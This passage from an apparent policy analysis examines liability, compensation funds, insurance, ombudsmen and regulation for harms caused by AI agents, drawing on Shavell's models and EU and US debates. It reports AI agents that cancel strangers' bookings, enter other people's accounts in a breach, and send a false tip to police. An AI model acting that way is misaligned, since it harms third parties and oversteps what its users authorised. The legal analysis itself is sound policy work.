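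Haykel describes a version of immunity that would protect developers only from claims by customers who had chosen to use their agents. Strangers could still sue. This seems fair, since customers can read the terms and choose another product, but it would not make a stranger's lawsuit any easier.

A compensation fund for harm caused by AI agents would need to check only that the harm happened and falls into a category the fund covers. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow category, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents. Such a fund could help someone whose savings an agent sent to a fraudster, a loss the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover.

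But a fund that covers only AI agents would lose part of the advantage of New Zealand's scheme, where the Accident Compensation Corporation does not have to establish whether a person, a machine or bad luck caused a fall. A fund for agents would have to verify that an agent was involved, or anyone with a missing payment could claim. Establishing the cause can also take a long time. The US vaccine injury fund, which according to Haykel has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, does not require claimants to prove carelessness. But a 2014 government audit found that most claims had taken several years, largely because it is often difficult to tell whether a vaccine caused an illness.

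Haykel points out that nobody has enough data on agents' mistakes to calculate what developers should contribute to a compensation fund. He recommends that the US government collect incident reports to fill this gap. If joining the fund were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid paying for their competitors' mistakes, leaving the fund with the riskiest ones.

### Faster payment and weaker deterrence

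The main objection to a compensation fund is that developers may take less care if they all share the cost of harm. Suppose twenty developers contribute equally to a fund that compensates all victims. One of them could prevent €1 million of harm a year by spending €200,000 on better safeguards, but its own contribution would fall by only €50,000, so it would lose money. If it had to compensate all its own victims, the same safeguards would save it €1 million, giving it a strong financial reason to pay for them.

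Few victims of AI agents sue. If lawsuits recovered only 5% of the harm, preventing it would save the developer just €50,000 under ordinary liability too. Liability would then deter the developer no better than the fund, while the fund would compensate the other 95%. The objection is therefore strongest for serious injuries, where victims have good reason to sue and a fair chance of winning, and weakest for small losses to people who may never identify the right company.

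The fund could charge each developer for the harm its own agents cause, but it would then have to find out whose agent was responsible. Haykel describes two compromises that keep some liability. In US states with no-fault car insurance, people with severe injuries can still sue. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay victims when the polluter will not or cannot, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

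The oil-spill model suits AI agents better because victims get paid without having to win a lawsuit, and the fund takes over the search for whoever was responsible. Unlike a single gym customer, a fund with its own lawyers and experts could afford to trace hundreds of similar cancellations to one version of a model. It would recover money from those responsible only if the law made them liable.

### Compulsory insurance and catastrophes

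Unlike a compensation fund, a compulsory liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so a stranger who cannot show that the developer was liable gets nothing from the insurer. But insurance does ensure that a small company or a private user can pay after causing serious harm. If the law also makes developers liable without fault, insurance comes close to a no-fault fund for victims.

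Car insurance is a model for protecting strangers. Under EU law, an injured pedestrian can claim directly from the driver's insurer. In Britain, insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar bureau could pay when an agent's user has disappeared. But victims of untraced drivers must still show that the driver was probably at fault, which may be harder with an agent.

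Insurers can also encourage safety by charging careful companies less or refusing to cover reckless ones. Like a fund, they need data on past losses to do this. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies.

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing for its stock-market launch that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to the article's headline, there may be no single insurer with the capacity. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits extend the warning to the whole industry in their complaint, citing an amended filing from November.

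Insurers can share a risk that is too large for any one of them. American nuclear operators have to buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. If the whole industry could not cover an AI catastrophe, the state would have to pay the rest or many victims would get nothing.

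Companies list remote dangers in IPO filings partly to protect themselves against later investor lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning about a worst-case AI disaster is not a forecast. But insurance can also fall short without a catastrophe. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

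### The waitlist and crowding-out cases

In the *waitlist case*, an ombudsman with the powers listed above could be the customer's best hope, provided the office heard about the incident. It could find the customer through the gym's records, ask the gym to offer the next free place, and make the developer pay a small sum if the developer had let its model experiment on real bookings. It could also look for similar complaints and pass them to a regulator.

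A fund would be less useful. Checking whether an agent had removed someone from a waiting list could easily cost more than a gym class is worth. A fixed payment without checks would attract claims from people who had simply missed out on a popular class. Liability insurance would not pay, because courts would very probably find that nobody owed the customer anything.

A fund cannot sensibly handle the *crowding-out case*. Suppose 200 learners tried to book by hand on the morning when sixty agents took all forty appointments. At most forty of the learners would have succeeded without the agents, and nobody can tell which ones. The fund would have to compensate all 200, most of whom would have missed out anyway, or choose between them arbitrarily.

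A public ombudsman could do more, if the test centre is a public body. The learner would not have to show that anyone had broken the law or that a particular user's agent had kept her from getting an appointment. She could complain that giving appointments to whoever clicks fastest is unfair to people without agents. In Britain, a member of parliament would have to pass on her complaint if it concerned a national agency. The ombudsman could recommend that the centre draw lots instead. The centre could ignore the recommendation, but following it would cost little. With 260 applicants for forty appointments, each learner would have about a 15% chance on any given day, instead of almost none.

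## Whether prevention without individual remedies leaves an accountability gap

OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach in a technical report, but that alone did not make it accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. OpenAI chose what to put in its report, and readers could not impose consequences on it. Once the AI Office and several attorneys general started asking questions, the company had to answer to them, but it still did not have to answer to the people whose accounts its agents had entered.

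Someone who says that preventive regulation leaves an accountability gap may mean any of three things:

- *Compensation gap:* victims have to bear their own losses.
- *Deterrence gap:* companies pay so little for the harm they cause that they skip precautions worth taking.
- *Explanation gap:* nobody has to tell victims what happened and defend it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A large fine may make a company more careful but give its past victims nothing. A compensation fund may pay those victims, but they may never learn whose agent was at fault.

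Philosophers use a similar term, *responsibility gap*, for cases where a learning system causes harm that no human chose or foresaw, so it is unclear whom to blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing multi-agent systems, lists four versions of this gap from the literature, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. But victims can go without compensation even when it is obvious who is to blame, such as when a developer knowingly skipped a required safety test.

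### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators act on few cases.
2. AI agents cause many small harms, scattered over many people.
3. General private law, such as negligence and product liability, misses much of this harm.
4. Much of the harm that agents do therefore has no consequence for those who could have prevented it.

The evidence for the first premise is recent, since the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that the office has reportedly questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their compliance, and that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, finds the enforcement too weak. No regulator appears to have penalised anyone over a cancelled booking.

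A regulator may not need many cases, because millions of agents can run on the same model and one order to its developer could change how all of them behave. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulation normally assumes that people know the risks of their activities and can control them. Autonomous agents weaken this assumption, but the paper concludes that regulators can still hold companies responsible for what their AI does.

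That is a good answer only when an agent's fault breaches a rule. There is probably no rule against a tendency to cancel strangers' gym bookings, for example.

The second premise has the least evidence and is best read as a plausible prediction, because nobody has counted the small harms that agents do to strangers. The known incidents are a poor guide to how common these harms are, since someone who loses a booking rarely knows that there is anything to report. If agents performed a billion tasks a day and only one in a million harmed a stranger, they would still harm 1,000 people a day. A sceptic could say that a few incidents do not make a pattern, and that developers have commercial reasons to fix agents that cause problems for gyms, since a gym can block them.

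The third premise is true of only some harms. Private law can help a patient who falls ill because an agent cancelled her insulin, but it usually can't help a stranger who loses only money or a place in a queue.

Another possible claim is *unjust enrichment*. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which presents case studies of agents that failed, notes that some legal scholars argue courts could use this law to take away profits that a developer made unjustly at other people's expense. Courts would then focus on the developer's gain rather than the victim's loss. But a developer earns the same subscription fee whether or not its agent removes someone from a waiting list, so it may have little profit to hand over. The paper calls the lack of established legal doctrine on failures by agents an open challenge.

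Even if all three premises are true, a company might still suffer consequences in the market, but these are weak when the victim is a stranger, because the company's customer may be pleased with the result. In the gym incident, for example, the agent's mistake moved its user up the list.

Active regulators do not necessarily close the explanation gap, because an authority can investigate thoroughly and never write to the victim. Shi and DiFranzo observe that the person who gives an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. A company may let users stop their agent and may have a complaints form, yet neither may be connected to the act that harmed someone who isn't a user. *AUDITA* describes a system that would produce certified records from which an investigator could work out what caused the harm. These records would make an explanation possible, but someone would still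 need a duty to give it to the victim.

### Shavell's four questions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares lawsuits with safety rules as ways of reducing accidents. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

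Differences in knowledge are mostly a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a developer usually knows more than a regulator about how its agent works and what a safeguard would cost. A developer that has to pay for the harm can use that knowledge to choose the right precautions. A regulator has an advantage when it receives incident reports from many companies and can see a danger that each of them underestimates.

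Whether those responsible can pay for a harm depends on its size. A large developer can pay for a cancelled booking, but a start-up or a private user may not be able to pay for a serious injury, and perhaps nobody could pay for a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from causing harm far beyond its means, so regulation is more important for such harms.

The case for regulation is also stronger when those who cause harm may escape a lawsuit. Shavell's main examples are pollution and health risks, where victims often cannot trace the source of the harm or each lose too little to sue. Both problems also arise with AI agents.

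The running costs of liability and regulation are harder to compare. Courts cost money only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too, so liability is cheaper when accidents are rare. But if agents cause thousands of €40 losses, handling each claim separately will probably cost more than the losses.

Shavell had already put these ideas into mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best amount for society is the one that minimises the total cost of precautions and expected harm:

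*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The company makes a different calculation. It has assets *y*, and if it causes harm, there is a probability *q* that somebody sues. Under liability alone, it therefore minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The company pays at most min(*h*, *y*), the smaller of the harm and its assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. If *q* is below 1 or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on precautions. A regulator can require more, but in Shavell's model it does not know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

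For this reason, combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator sets a fairly low minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to take further precautions. In Shavell's example, an accident could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If each company has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the best minimum standard requires it to spend $70 on precautions. If each has only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard rises to $86.12. Lawsuits then no longer make any company do more than the standard requires, so adding liability brings no benefit.

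If very few victims of AI agents sue, regulation alone is best in Shavell's model, which weakens the case for individual lawsuits as a deterrent. But the model counts only the cost of precautions and harm, not whether victims receive compensation or an explanation. It also treats the chance of a lawsuit as fixed, although lawmakers can raise it by requiring companies to notify victims or by making group claims easier.

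Regulation also has to contain a rule against the harm. By Shavell's reasoning, regulation should be strongest where victims are least likely to sue, including where small losses are spread over many strangers, but the AI Act concentrates on high-risk uses and large-scale risks. When an ordinary agent that makes bookings causes harm, the regulator may therefore have no suitable rule to enforce, and the victims may have no practical way to sue.

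### A €1 million safeguard

Suppose a company's agents cost 100,000 strangers €40 each every year, or €4 million. A safeguard that makes the agents ask before they cancel anything belonging to someone else would prevent this and cost the company €1 million a year, leaving society €3 million a year better off.

However, only 2% of the victims claim. Even if every claim succeeds, the company pays €80,000, so it saves €920,000 by skipping the safeguard. Installing the safeguard would be cheaper only if more than a quarter of the victims claimed.

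The table shows how a fine or a group claim could change this decision. The group claims replace the individual claims, and the figures exclude legal costs.

| What the company expects if it skips the safeguard | Average yearly cost | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Successful claims by 2% of victims | €80,000 | No |
| The same claims, plus a 5% chance of a €15 million fine | €830,000 | No |
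| The same claims, plus a 10% chance of a €15 million fine | €1.58 million | Yes |
| A group claim that 10% of victims join, with a 50% chance of success | €200,000 | No |
| A group claim that covers 80% of victims unless they opt out, with a 50% chance of success | €1.6 million | Yes |

A €15 million fine is enough to deter the company if it puts the chance of being fined at just over 6%. The AI Act allows even higher fines for companies with a large turnover, so a regulator that acts on few cases can still deter companies. But €15 million would be a severe penalty for €4 million of harm, and an authority has to keep its fines proportionate. It also cannot fine the company unless the missing safeguard breaches the Act. For an agent that makes ordinary bookings, the chance of a fine may currently be close to zero.

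The victims would receive none of the fine. But if the threat of a fine persuades the company to buy the safeguard, none of those 100,000 people loses €40, which is better for them than having to claim it back. Compensation matters when harm happens anyway, either because a company misjudged the risk or because no reasonable safeguard would have prevented it.

A court could also make up for the missing claims by awarding each successful claimant 50 times their loss, or €2,000 instead of €40. The company would then expect to pay the full €4 million. But such awards would attract more claimants, including dishonest ones, and the company could soon pay far more than the harm it caused.

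In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), Shavell considers a tax on expected harm. He would use liability as far as it works and tax only the harm that nobody sues over, which is €3.92 million in this example. He prefers liability because a tax requires the state to estimate harm in advance, whereas liability makes companies pay only for harm that has occurred.

### The case against letting individuals sue

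Lawsuits can also make companies too cautious. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from entering a market or developing something new. Suppose an agent that rebooks cancelled flights creates €5 million of benefits a year, including €1 million in profit for its developer, and costs strangers €500,000 a year in lost seats. The benefits exceed the harm, but if the developer expects mistaken judgments to cost it €1.5 million a year, it will withdraw the agent.

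Safety standards set in advance can reduce this uncertainty. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that in some situations a company that meets the standards should be immune from lawsuits. Shavell notes that under the usual legal principle, following the rules does not protect a company from liability. Changing that principle for AI agents would make sense only if the standards covered the harms agents actually cause, because otherwise victims would lose their claims and get no protection in return.

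Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, sees a particular danger in private enforcement of the EU's digital laws because the laws are new and companies often cannot tell what they require. A company that faces both regulators and many private claimants may give up even lawful products. Courts could make this worse by contradicting one another, whereas a regulator can set one standard for everyone. For example, one court might require an agent to ask its user before cancelling anything, while another might accept a log of the cancellation and a way to undo it.

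Regulators may also be better than courts at judging the risk. They can employ engineers, test a model repeatedly and compare incidents across companies. A judge usually sees one injured person and the experts each side has hired, not the thousands of people for whom the same agent worked well. And if claims are cheap to bring, some claimants will sue without a good case in the hope of a settlement.

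Sierek's most specific argument against third-party claims concerns Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make high-risk systems understandable to deployers. If anyone harmed by a breach could sue, a provider would owe compensation for financial losses to people it could not count or identify in advance. Sierek thinks it is enough for deployers to be able to sue under their contract with the provider, because EU law requires enforcement to be reasonably effective, not as effective as possible.

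That solution works when the deployer loses money, but not when the whole loss falls on a stranger who cannot sue the deployer, because the deployer then has nothing to claim back from the provider. Sierek does argue that EU law requires private claims for breaches of many AI Act duties, because authorities struggle to detect the breaches or because the duties govern relations between private parties.

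Together, these objections make a strong case against giving everyone a right to sue over any breach and any loss. They are less persuasive against group claims that a court must approve, or against an ombudsman who can award small sums. They also apply better to famous incidents than to everyday ones, since a developer may face too many lawsuits after a well-publicised break-in but none over 5,000 cancelled bookings.

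### Brussels and Washington

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether AI companies should face new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the question divided the parties supporting the Commission's president. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "completely different planet" for wanting more regulation.

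The Socialists want the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. According to the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, they also oppose reopening the AI Act, so they would add liability to the existing rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape responsibility when the maker of an exploding phone charger has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

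In Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026), Commissioner Jozef Síkela defends the withdrawal, saying that national governments were reluctant to continue and that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects in the same article that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

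Opinion does not divide neatly between left and right. Voss, the conservative who criticised the AI Act's enforcement, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements. But the Socialists and Greens will find it hard to revive the withdrawn AI liability directive. In December 2025, most members of the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Bertuzzi, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, 2025).

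The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, which is nearly the opposite of the European centre-right's view, but it has not relied on lawsuits alone. Stanciuc reports that on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that delays and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". The warning may influence a company that wants good relations with the government, but it does not give victims any rights.

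The centre-right's position leaves a compensation gap for people whose losses fall outside product liability and data protection law. It would be easier to defend if the AI Act required ordinary agents to ask before interfering with strangers' bookings or accounts, because the law would then deter harm even when victims never sue.

Restoring the directive would help some of these victims prove their case, but the gym customer would still receive nothing. Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger applies mainly to injuries and damaged property, which the new Product Liability Directive already covers. Her liability act would go further only if it included financial losses, and it would then have to address Sierek's concern about unlimited claims.

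The American position leaves more harm uncovered. It depends on victims finding out what happened and being able to afford a lawsuit, and on laws that often require proof of intent or carelessness. It is weakest for harms too small to sue over and harms too large for anyone to pay for. A lawsuit also usually comes after the damage, while a safety rule can require a test before release. The Socialists' position comes closest of the three to the combination of regulation and liability that Shavell prefers.

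### Sixty agents and forty appointments

None of these proposals would help the learner in the *crowding-out case*, who cannot book a driving test because sixty other people's agents take all forty appointments. Nobody broke a rule or skipped a safeguard, so a fine or a group claim would have no misconduct to deter.

Shavell's calculation would not show a loss either. Forty people take their driving test with or without the agents, because each appointment one learner misses goes to another. The harm is in who gets the appointments. Someone who believes public services should be equally open to people without AI agents will object, but that is a view about fairness, which an estimate of total costs cannot confirm or refute.

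The competition may also waste money. If 260 learners each pay €10 a month for an agent, they spend €2,600 a month to compete for the same number of tests. Nobody can safely stop paying while the others continue, even though all would be better off if they agreed to stop.

A legislature could make the agents' conduct unlawful. In 2016, the United States similarly passed the BOTS Act, which banned software that gets around ticket sellers' security measures and purchase limits. Congress left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, so a fan who missed a concert still had no right to sue under the Act. The Commission brought its first cases about four years later.

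A ban on booking driving tests through agents would also harm some people. A blind person, for example, may rely on an agent to use a badly designed website and book a test for their partner, the household's only driver. The test centre could also draw lots for appointments, keep some for people who book by phone, or hire more examiners. Each option favours different people or costs public money, and a court cannot choose for the centre when nobody has broken the law.
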